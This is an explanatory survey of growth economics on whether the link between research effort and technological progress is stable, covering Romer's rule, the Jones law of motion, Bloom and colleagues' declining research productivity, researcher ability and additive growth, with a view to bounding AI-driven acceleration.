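# Research Effort and the Speed of Technological Advance: Is the Relationship Stable, and Can It Bound How Fast an AI Developer Could Accelerate?

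## What is being compared: research effort and the speed of advance

Economists who study growth treat new technology as something people produce. Researchers put in effort, and as a result crops yield more, chips hold more transistors, or a whole economy gets more output from the same labour and machinery. For more than thirty years, economists have tried to write down the rule that links research effort to the speed of improvement, and to check it against historical records. If the rule is stable, those records can help estimate how much faster a technology would advance if research effort suddenly multiplied.

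Some forecasts about AI depend on how research effort affects the speed of technological advance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They write that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. These figures describe effort, so using them to forecast technological progress requires a rule relating effort to speed. Ten times the effort might bring ten times the speed, twice the speed, or only a temporary increase.

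### The quantities

A hypothetical bicycle maker wants its electric bikes to go further on one charge. The current model covers 50 km, which is the technology level, A. Ten engineers work on the problem, and they are the research effort, E. If they raise the range by 3% in a year, the speed of advance is 3% a year. Research productivity is the speed divided by the effort, here 0.3% a year per engineer.

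Speed here is proportional, so going from 50 km to 51.5 km counts the same as going from 100 km to 103 km. It could be defined in other ways. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the best-known attempt to measure research productivity, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as a proportional improvement. They concede that this is "just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

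Few industries publish a head count of the people working on one problem, so economists usually start from spending on research and development (R&D) and divide it by a researcher's wage. If the bicycle maker's research budget doubles while engineers' pay also doubles, it still employs ten people. Judged by the raw budget, its research productivity would seem to have halved, and the same false decline would appear in any economy where better technology raises pay. Dividing by the wage also roughly adjusts for talent, since a firm that hires the best people first pays its later recruits less. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods, that the next researcher a field hires may differ from the average one in ways that this adjustment does not capture.

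### From Romer's rule to the law of motion

The simplest rule is that speed is proportional to effort, and Romer (1990) built a theory of growth on it in *Endogenous Technological Change*. In his model, the number of new designs each year is proportional to the skilled labour in research multiplied by the stock of existing designs. An engineer today gets more done than one with the same training a hundred years ago, because today's engineer can draw on a century of solved problems. Dividing both sides by the stock of designs gives a growth rate that depends only on the number of researchers. If ten engineers improve the bike by 3% a year, twenty improve it by 6% a year, and either rate continues for ever. In the model, a permanent government subsidy for research therefore raises growth permanently.

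Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made that assumption because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking, and he treated whether they would shrink as an empirical question.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in American R&D had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it had grown from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under Romer's rule, growth should have multiplied too. Yet the growth of total factor productivity (TFP, output per combined unit of labour and capital) showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and gradually fell in France and Japan. American growth was also steady over a longer period. A straight trend fitted to the logarithm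 of income per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, would have overestimated income in that year by only about 5%.

Growth rates are noisy, and Jones's 95% interval for the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is wide, from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But even the top of that range is far below what Romer's rule predicts. Income per person grew at about 1.9% a year after 1950, while under the rule a fivefold increase in researchers should have pushed growth towards 9 or 10%. Knowledge also crosses borders, which makes a single country a doubtful unit of comparison, but this doesn't help the rule much. Jones replied that research had expanded in all four countries, so pooling them doesn't change the result.

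Some economists offered a better defence, arguing that the national totals were misleading. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product, and the extra researchers may simply be spread across them. Each product would then have about as many researchers as before and improve about as fast, so its research productivity would be constant. National data can't show whether this is true, so Bloom and colleagues looked for data on individual crops, chips and firms.

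Jones's own repair was to let the stock of existing knowledge help less than proportionally. A companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, worked out the full theory. Erdil and colleagues give the general form the name "Jones law of motion":

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the absolute gain per unit of time (kilometres of range per year, for the bicycle maker), and c is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing through by A turns the gain into a speed:

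speed of advance = c · E^λ / A^β

The difficulty exponent β determines how quickly percentage gains get harder as the technology improves. At β = 0 they don't get harder, which (with λ = 1) is Romer's rule. At β = 1 a team of fixed size adds the same number of kilometres every year, so its percentage gains shrink as the range grows. Between 0 and 1 the team adds more kilometres each year, but not enough to keep its percentage gains constant. Above 1 it adds fewer kilometres each year. With β = 2, for example, once the range has doubled, the same team achieves a quarter of its former percentage gain.

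The duplication exponent λ describes how the speed of advance at a given moment depends on the research effort at that moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of engineers doubles this year's speed, but if λ = 0.5, it multiplies the speed by only 1.41, because the newcomers partly repeat what others are doing, a loss economists call "stepping on toes". Nobody knows the right value in general. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, partly because spending divided by wages already discounts weaker recruits, and they check their main results at 0.75. They also remark that λ probably depends on the pace of hiring, since doubling a field's research within one year should cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. This point matters more for AI, where the increase in question would be sudden.

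### Reading the returns from two growth rates

Suppose a technology has improved at a constant percentage rate for a long time, while effort has also grown at a constant rate. The speed of advance is then constant, so E^λ / A^β must be constant too. A quantity raised to a power grows at the exponent times its own growth rate. The top of the fraction therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, g_E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of the technology, g_A. The fraction stays constant only if the two match:

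λ · g_E = β · g_A, and so g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. We can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort, without knowing the exponents λ and β separately.

If the bicycle maker's team grows by 6% a year while the range keeps growing by 3%, r is 0.5, and each doubling of effort multiplies the range by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. After about 23 years, the firm has forty engineers, the bike covers 100 km, and the range is still growing by 3% a year. If the team had stayed at ten, progress would have slowed each year, and with β = 2 the bike would have taken 50 years to reach 100 km.

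However, the two growth rates determine only r, not λ and β separately. An r of 0.5 fits both λ = 1 with β = 2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1, and both pairs produce the same smooth history. They give different results when effort jumps. If the firm goes from ten engineers to forty overnight and then resumes hiring at 6% a year, the first pair makes the speed leap from 3% to 12% a year, and after ten years the bike covers about 104 km. With the second pair, the speed rises only to 6%, and the ten-year range is 85 km. Without the jump, it would have been 67 km. In both cases the speed then sinks back towards 3%, and the range settles at twice what it would otherwise have been. So r determines the size of the eventual gain, while λ strongly affects how soon it arrives. Estimating how fast an AI developer could move within a year or two therefore also requires λ, which can't be inferred from decades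 of steady growth.

Erdil and colleagues consider the division fit for rough estimates. It is exact when effort and technology both grow exponentially, but it can mislead when λ is small and growth is less regular. Long periods of smooth growth don't prove a steady state, either. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people stayed longer in education, the economy allocated its resources better, and a rising share of the world's effort went into research. Dividing growth in income per person by growth in research over those decades would attribute to research gains that came partly from longer education.

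The estimate of r also depends on whose research is counted. The range of an electric bike depends on battery chemists at other companies as well as on the maker's own engineers. If that wider group grew by only 3% a year, the same bikes would yield an r of 1 instead of 0.5. Erdil and colleagues describe this problem for chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. Bloom and colleagues dropped the falling price of light, an otherwise attractive case, because they could not combine the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs into a single series.

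The technology level can be just as hard to measure. Economists infer TFP from a model, and Erdil and colleagues compare two sets of estimates of its growth in China after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other of roughly zero. An error of that size carries over directly into the estimate of r.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who say the relationship between effort and progress is stable may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

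They may mean that research productivity is constant, so a year of one researcher's work brings the same percentage improvement now as it did fifty years ago. This is Romer's rule. Bloom and colleagues tested it and found that it failed in nearly every series they examined.

They may instead mean that λ and β stay fixed within a field, whatever happens to research productivity. The bicycle maker shows how this can be true even when research productivity falls sharply. In the first year, each engineer accounted for a 0.3% improvement. Twenty-three years later, forty engineers produce the same 3% a year, so each accounts for 0.075%. Research productivity has fallen by three quarters, but neither exponent has changed, and anyone who knew them at the start could have predicted the fall. When β is above zero and λ is no greater than 1, the law of motion implies that research productivity declines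 whenever the technology improves, so a decline is not evidence that the law has broken down.

It isn't evidence that the exponents are constant, either. Testing that means estimating them, and because the law has three unknowns (λ, β and c), even a noiseless record needs at least four measurements of the technology level. Real records are noisy and need more. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort made no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, so many series are probably too short or too smooth to show the effect of effort. In those fields, the constancy of the exponents remains an assumption.

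The most ambitious claim is that different fields share the same exponents, so that a number measured for crops or chips would also apply to AI. The theory doesn't require this. Bloom and colleagues note that products with quite different values of β can all improve exponentially, provided the research on each keeps growing. Suppose a tyre company also expands its research by 6% a year, and its tyres last 12% longer each year, so its r is 2. Permanently quadrupling research effort would eventually double the bicycle's range, but it would make the tyres last sixteen times as long. Using the tyre figure for the bicycle would therefore overestimate the gain in range by a factor of eight. Such a mistake would matter more for AI, because whether r is above or below 1 roughly determines whether a technology that carries out its own research keeps accelerating or slows down.

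## Research productivity and its decline

Under Romer's rule, a field that multiplies its researchers by eighteen should advance eighteen times as fast. Bloom and colleagues checked that prediction against records for the whole American economy, computer chips, four crops, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and more than 1,700 listed companies. Research effort grew in every field, but the speed of advance kept pace only for cotton, and only under the broader of two measures of research.

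To turn R&D spending into effort, Bloom and colleagues mostly used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. R&D budgets also pay for equipment, so the result is the number of graduates a budget could have hired rather than a head count. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave similar results. The figures below come from their 2017 working paper. The version published in 2020 reports the same main finding, that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

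### What they counted as progress

For the economy as a whole, progress is average TFP growth in each decade. Effort comes from the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. Effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

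The national record also shows that a steady number of inventors was not enough for steady growth. It should have been enough if existing technologies get harder to improve but people keep the economy growing at the same rate by inventing new ones, as they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. No study of a single product could test that explanation. Bloom and colleagues note that it could still hold if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products while the number inventing new ones stayed constant. They think this unlikely because no growth model they know of explains why a growing population would divide its researchers that way.

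For chips, they used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, growing 35% a year. They treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, so their measure of research productivity fell by the same factor that research effort rose by. If chip progress has slowed in recent years, the true fall is larger.

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the output is the average American yield per acre. Bad weather can cut a harvest sharply in a single year, so growth is calculated from smoothed yields over the following five years. It averaged about 1.5% a year.

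Progress in medicine was harder to measure. They first counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year, but this count gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. They therefore also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, multiplying together the share of deaths due to a disease, the years of life lost in a typical death from it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, a typical death from it means twelve lost years of life, and its death rate falls by 2%. The gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per thousand people. Both medical measures count absolute gains, unlike the percentage growth used elsewhere. This choice matters, and a later section examines it.

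For listed companies, the study measured innovation by growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker, averaged over each decade from the 1980s to the 2010s. It included only companies that reported research spending, and only decades in which the company grew, on the grounds that innovation doesn't make a company shrink.

| Output and the research counted | Period | Growth of effort over the period | Yearly change in research productivity |
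|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | −3.4% |
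| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | −6.1% |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | −0.6% |
| All cancers, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | −6.8% |
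| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | −10.1% |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% |
| Listed companies, sales | 3 decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% |
| Listed companies, market value | 3 decades | 3.1-fold | −9.2% |
| Listed companies, employment | 3 decades | 4.0-fold | −14.5% |
| Listed companies, sales per worker | 3 decades | 1.6-fold | −4.5% |

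Research productivity fell in 20 of these 21 series, though many of them measure the same output in two ways. The exception is cotton, where yield growth nearly tripled over the period while research that includes crop protection grew only 1.7-fold. Corn's yield growth fell by more than half even as seed research expanded 23-fold, so corn had the steepest fall in research productivity of the four crops.

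The yearly averages also hide periods when productivity rose. Productivity in cancer research increased from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then declined quickly. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that in some fields ideas get easier to find before they get harder. Productivity in drug research had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then recovered enough that the total fall by 2014 was fivefold.

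The company data cover far more of the economy than the case studies do, but they are a weaker test. Of the 469 companies with sales records for three decades, 12% had rising research productivity and only 4% had roughly constant productivity. But as the paper acknowledges, sales can grow or stall for many reasons unrelated to ideas. A company that lists its shares when young and then matures will often grow more slowly while its research budget rises, even if ideas in its field are no harder to find. Excluding shrinking companies does not explain the result. When the paper includes them and treats their growth as 1% a year, research productivity still falls by 10.3% a year.

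### Matching research to its results

The least certain part of this method is deciding which research contributed to which output. For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" starts with the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. Many of these companies also do research unrelated to transistor density, so the paper uses patents to estimate the relevant share. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. The baseline estimate is an 18-fold rise in research effort. Weighting every firm's budget by its semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold rise, while counting the whole budgets of specialist chip firms and giving less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips gives a 26-fold rise.

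Counting only Intel's research would have shown a 347-fold rise in effort. In 1971 Intel was a new company with 0.4% of the industry's research, and most of the work behind its early chips was done elsewhere. Anyone who measures a young company's progress against only its own research budget will have the same problem, including anyone studying a single AI developer.

Leaving out relevant research distorts the trend only if the share left out changes over time. If the data missed half of all chip research in every year, measured effort would still grow at the true rate. But if they captured half of the relevant work in 1971 and all of it in 2014, they would overstate the growth of effort, and therefore the fall in research productivity, by a factor of two. For this reason, the data include firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which were important in the early years but have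 since faded. Including irrelevant research also overstates the growth of effort if its share of the total grows.

An error of this kind would have to be enormous for Romer's rule to hold for chips. Even using the count that rose 8-fold, constant research productivity would require that the count omitted seven eighths of the relevant research in 1971 and none of it in 2014.

Discoveries borrowed from other fields are less of a problem. When a materials scientist outside the industry finds something that improves chips, measured speed rises but measured effort doesn't, so research productivity looks higher than it is. Borrowing can therefore hide a decline, but it can create a false one only if chipmakers borrowed more in the early 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they did.

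For crops, it matters more which research is counted. The narrow count covers breeding and genetic modification, and the wide count adds work on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection. The wide count is probably the better match for yields, since they depend on pest control as well as seed. Corn research grew 23-fold by the narrow count and 5.3-fold by the wide one. Both counts leave out research on machinery and farm management, and neither allows for changes in how farmers use what they buy, although these affect yields too.

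No one publishes research budgets for individual diseases over such long periods, so the study counted PubMed papers on each disease and, separately, those reporting clinical trials. These counts are a rough substitute because the number of papers per scientist can change. People may also avoid heart disease for reasons that have little to do with medical research. For all cancers together, research productivity falls by 0.6% a year if all papers are counted and by 5.1% if only those reporting trials are, so this series shows a decline but gives almost no idea of its size.

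Bloom and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that established firms have shifted towards defensive R&D that protects their market position without improving the product. If so, part of the decline would reflect how companies use their researchers rather than how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

### Germany and China

The United States was the technological leader for most of this period, and its post-war growth was unusually fast, so its decline in research productivity might partly have been a return to normal. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the company-level method to Germany and China, the largest research spenders in Europe and Asia. The German data came from a voluntary official innovation survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, half of which had 31 or fewer employees. Only 1,121 firms had a long enough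 record for the main test. The Chinese data covered 3,947 companies listed on the domestic stock market between 2001 and 2019, most of them much larger than the German firms, and 516 of these qualified for the test.

In Germany, research effort grew by between 1.5% and 4.9% a year, depending on the measure of output, and research productivity fell by between 2.4% and 7.8%. The average fall was 5.2%, so research productivity halved about every fourteen years. Boeing and Hünermund point out that this is very close to the American figure of thirteen years, but that figure is for the whole US economy. A closer match is the comparison of American companies over two decades, in which research productivity fell by 13.6% a year measured by sales and 10.3% measured by employment, against 7.8% and 7.0% in Germany. German firms had also expanded their research more slowly. The German results confirm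 that research productivity is falling, but they don't suggest that it falls at a common rate.

The Chinese results are far more extreme. Effort grew by 21% to 24% a year and research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year, a rate that would halve it about every three years. To keep research productivity constant, the typical company would have needed its sales to grow roughly seven times as fast in the second decade as in the first, and few markets could support that. So the fall reflects how fast Chinese research effort grew at least as much as any shortage of ideas. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the average rate, because within the 2010s the fall slowed to 7.3% a year.

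Later work adds only a little. *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Böing and Hünermund, 2023) repeats the same estimates. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) is more useful. It compares 18 developed countries, where the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010 while TFP growth stayed near 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped. Research productivity therefore more than halved, at least in the national totals.

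### Did the average researcher get worse?

All of these calculations assume that a unit of research effort in 2010 was as good as a unit in 1970. Ekerdt and Wu doubt this. By their count, researchers grew from 0.6% of the American workforce in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, the expansion must have drawn in people less suited to it, and output per researcher would have fallen even if ideas had stayed as easy to find.

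Dividing R&D spending by a wage corrects for differences in researchers' ability only if the wage is for someone of fixed ability. Suppose a company pays ten engineers $100,000 each, then hires ten more who get half as much done and earn $50,000 each. It now has the equivalent of fifteen of its original engineers. Dividing its $1.5 million payroll by the original $100,000 wage gives fifteen, but dividing by the new average wage of $75,000 gives twenty, the head count. Ekerdt and Wu argue that Bloom and colleagues did something close to the second calculation by using average graduate pay, which reflects any fall in graduates' average ability. Bloom and colleagues had noted in their working paper that the spread of college education could bias their wage series.

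Nobody recorded the research ability of American scientists in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. They combined census records going back to 1960 with a survey that asks college graduates whether research or development is their main activity at work. Earnings have become much more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if colleges had been admitting people from further down the range of ability. Researchers who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had been earning nearly 20% more than the colleagues they left behind. People on the border between research and other work therefore seem to be weaker than the typical researcher but stronger than the typical graduate outside research.

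They then built a model in which people of differing abilities decide whether to go to college, and graduates decide whether to do research. They adjusted the spread of abilities until the model reproduced the earnings patterns, then calculated the average ability of researchers over time. The average fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because the share of the workforce with a college education grew from about 10% to 37%. Competition between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised the average, because a smaller share of graduates went into research and those who did tended to be the more able.

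The number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year over this period. A 49% fall in average ability is about 1.2% a year, so ability-adjusted effort grew by 1.4% a year. When TFP growth is steady, research productivity falls as fast as effort rises, so declining ability accounts for a little under half of the economy-wide fall. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, the adjustment lowers the difficulty exponent β from 1.72 to 0.93. It also raises the long-run growth rate predicted by such models by a factor of 1.85, because talent stops being diluted once researchers are a constant share of the workforce, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

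The estimate depends heavily on Ekerdt and Wu's assumption that a wider range of ability explains the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates. They acknowledge that other causes would bias the result. For example, pay might have spread out because employers began to reward the same differences in skill more generously. Their July 2026 supplement puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, but if the increase in inequality due to ability were 10% smaller, the estimated fall would be about 15% smaller.

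Other evidence points in the same direction but doesn't establish the size of the effect. The supplement compares test scores for two generations of young Americans. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later generation, but other workers' scores did not shift in this way. Inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s collected about 40% fewer citations in their early careers than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year and the type of technology. Newer inventors might also be doing worse because they have more to learn before they can contribute, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

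Even if Ekerdt and Wu are entirely right, Romer's rule still fails. If the average ability of chip researchers had halved, the 18-fold rise in effort would amount to a 9-fold rise, and chips still did not improve any faster. Their argument matters more for forecasts about AI. Copies of a single AI model all have the same ability, so adding more of them wouldn't dilute talent the way expanding a human profession does. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, estimates that attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find would be too pessimistic about what those copies could achieve.

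### Why the fall does not give the returns

Research productivity falls in nearly every series, even after any plausible correction to the effort data, so the first of the three kinds of stability, constant research productivity, almost never holds. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to r, because when a technology improves at a steady rate, the yearly fall mainly reflects how quickly the field grew.

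Research productivity fell at almost the same rate for soybean seeds and chips, by 7.3% and 6.8% a year, as research effort grew 23-fold and 18-fold. Yet soybean yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, while the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014.

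## Exponential or linear progress: how the yardstick changes the answer

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for soybeans and chips because they measured progress in both as percentage growth. If they had counted added bushels and transistors instead, research productivity would still have fallen for soybeans but risen enormously for chips.

Suppose a seed company employs 20 breeders, and every year their work adds 2 bushels to a yield that starts at 100 bushels an acre. After 50 years the yield is 200 bushels, and 20 breeders still add 2 bushels a year. Their productivity hasn't changed if it's measured in bushels, but it has halved if it's measured in percentages, because 2 bushels is 2% of 100 but only 1% of 200. A rival company gets the same yields, but has to expand from 20 breeders to 80 to keep adding 2 bushels a year.

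| | Yield | Yearly gain | Bushels per breeder | Percentage gain per breeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, first year | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| First company after 50 years, 20 breeders | 200 | 2 (1%) | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Rival after 50 years, 80 breeders | 200 | 2 (1%) | 0.025 | 0.0125% |

The rival's productivity falls fourfold when measured in bushels and eightfold when measured in percentages. The two figures always differ by the factor by which the technology has grown, which here is two, so the yardstick matters little for a technology that has only doubled. For soybean seed research, the yearly decline in percentage terms compounds to a roughly 18-fold fall over forty years. Soybean yields at most doubled in that time, so the bushels gained per unit of effort still fell at least ninefold.

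Chips are at the other extreme. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, 2021), an online essay, calculates that the number of transistors on a chip was growing, in absolute terms, more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Dividing by the 18-fold rise in effort gives a 64,197-fold increase in research productivity, whereas Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold decrease. Either yardstick can be reasonable. A design that needs 10% fewer components makes room for about 11% more transistors, however many the chip already holds, but other improvements might add a fixed number.

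The law of motion covers both cases with different values of β, so forecasters don't have to settle what an idea is. The first seed company's record fits β = 1 (with λ = 1). A forecaster who uses that value will expect 20 more breeders to add 2 extra bushels a year, whichever yardstick they prefer. A fall in percentage terms doesn't by itself show that a fixed team achieves less each year in absolute terms.

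It is harder to choose which quantity to call the technology level. The number of transistors that fit in a given area rises with the square of how narrow their parts are, so narrowness grows half as fast as the count each year. Measuring technology by narrowness instead of the count would therefore halve r but leave the percentage decline in research productivity unchanged. The choice of measure raises the same problem for AI software.

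Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages in some cases, but for medicine they counted years of life gained, arguing that life expectancy usually rises in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields also rose in a straight line, yet the study measured them in percentages. They add that anyone who picks a yardstick to fit the historical trend will always find roughly constant output, so measured productivity will fall whenever effort grows.

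The inconsistency barely affects the medical results. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.18 years annually since 1950. Its total rise between 1975 and 2006 was less than a tenth, so absolute and percentage measures give nearly the same results. A less conventional yardstick would change them more. The risk of dying climbs steeply with age, so each added year of life might take more ideas than the last. Under one version of that assumption, Guzey and colleagues find that medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold over the period.

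### Does the whole economy grow in a straight line?

Growth theory usually assumes that TFP rises by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by a constant amount. If TFP in the United States is set at 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% at first, but only about 1.2% forty years later, when TFP had doubled. On this account, American productivity growth has slowed in percentage terms because the same yearly gain is divided by a higher level of TFP.

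Over a few decades, a straight line and a gentle exponential curve fit the data about equally well, so Philippon compares their forecasts. He imagines two economists in 1983 who have only American data since 1947. One projects growth at a constant percentage rate, and the other projects a straight line. By 2019, the exponential forecast is far too high, while the linear forecast has stayed close to the actual figures.

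He then tests both models on data from 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. For each year, he estimates the recent trend under each model and projects TFP ten years ahead. The linear forecasts are better in every country, and the exponential model's typical error is 30% to 60% larger. TFP followed a nearly straight line even in Taiwan, where it grew fivefold between 1955 and 2017. Incomes can still rise by larger amounts each year, because higher TFP encourages investment, which gives workers more capital.

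The line bends occasionally. American TFP gained 0.017 a year before about 1933 and 0.057 a year afterwards, in units of its 1890 level, and Philippon connects the change with the spread of electricity. In British income data he finds earlier bends around 1650 and 1830. He suggests a bend has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring in any year, and that its size depends on the level TFP has already reached. TFP could then rise linearly within each technological era but still curve upwards over centuries.

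Discoveries compound in the exponential model but not in the linear one. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. TFP today would be 58% higher in the exponential model, because every later improvement would have built on a higher base, but only 10% higher in the linear model. He points out that a microscope that leads to new medicines is an example of compounding only if the medicines help to build better microscopes. He finds few such loops outside computing and thinks they are nearly impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

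*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares how probable the linear and exponential models make the American data since 1954. The data are 50 times more probable under the linear model. Most of that advantage arises because yearly fluctuations in percentage growth have become smaller, which a linear model produces automatically. Once both models allow for changing volatility, the factor drops to 1.56, enough to move someone from 50% confidence in the linear model to 61%. On a much longer British series, with bends at Philippon's dates in both models, the exponential model is favored by a factor of 3,742, though according to the post, a factor that large may reflect a fitting error.

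Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) later ran a more thorough test in *Is Growth Additive?* (this is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who proposed the repair to Romer's rule). They start with 90% confidence in the exponential model in 1890 and update it according to how well each model predicts American TFP ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 are inconclusive, but by the end of the record they put nearly all the weight on the linear model. The result holds when they let volatility change between periods, which answers much of the earlier objection.

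Their near-certainty probably overstates the evidence, because forecasts made in successive years overlap, so one slow decade counts against the exponential model many times. The test partly corrects for this by deliberately discounting the forecast scores. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a path that curves upwards more gently than an exponential. The post-war record therefore gives good reason to doubt constant percentage growth, but somewhat weaker reason to believe in an exactly straight line.

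### Constant steps from growing effort

Even if TFP grows by a constant amount each year, research productivity has fallen, because research effort has grown. The number of scientists and engineers in American R&D rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. If TFP rose by the same 0.0245 each year, the absolute gain per researcher fell fivefold. TFP nearly doubled over the same period, so the percentage gain per researcher fell about ninefold. Switching from percentage to absolute gains therefore removes less than half of the decline, measured in doublings.

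The same figures show what linear growth implies for β. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that their results correspond to a β close to 1 for the economy as a whole. But if β and λ were both 1, five times as many researchers should have produced yearly gains five times as large. With λ = 1, constant gains would require a β of about 3.6, which means that a team of fixed size would add a smaller absolute amount each year. A lower λ would reduce that figure, but β must be above 1 as long as extra effort has any effect.

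Philippon concedes, and the 2026 paper repeats, that describing how TFP moves doesn't explain why so much more research was needed to move it. Callum Jones and colleagues add that official R&D figures capture only part of the effort that goes into innovation. If unrecorded effort grew more slowly than formal R&D, true effort rose less than fivefold and β is lower. Philippon also mentions a theory in which researchers try combinations at random and only the best result matters. If the number of attempts grows exponentially, the best result can improve linearly.

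TFP may also be a poor measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982. In those years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Recessions, regulation and how firms use their resources all affect TFP, so its linear growth can't show that individual technologies also advance linearly.

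In an analysis of chips on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón found that the apparent decline in research productivity remains after excluding companies that may have been inefficient. Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD later improved its processors much faster. Ricón therefore excluded chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment. Their research effort, adjusted for wages, still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

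Ricón instead takes it to mean that the models may be wrong, not that science is at fault. If steady percentage progress has always required exponentially growing effort, a falling ratio is not evidence that researchers or their institutions have gotten worse. He is right, and the law of motion with β above zero gives the same result. But he can't explain why problems should get harder faster than tools get better, and estimating β from data doesn't explain it either.

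*Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) rejects the whole approach. It accepts the criticism that evidence from selected industries can't settle whether research in general is becoming less productive, and proposes studying how knowledge as a whole develops and changes the use of resources. The criticism is fair, since economists study the fields that keep good records. But a global indicator would also need units, so researchers would still have to choose between absolute and percentage gains. It would also be less useful for forecasting a single technology, where the effort and the result need to match.

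### Spreading research over more products

Constant research productivity can also be defended by still measuring progress in percentages but changing the measure of effort. The argument is that a growing economy spreads its extra researchers over more kinds of product, so effort should be measured as research per product. Growth would then depend on the share of resources a society devotes to research, not on the total number of researchers.

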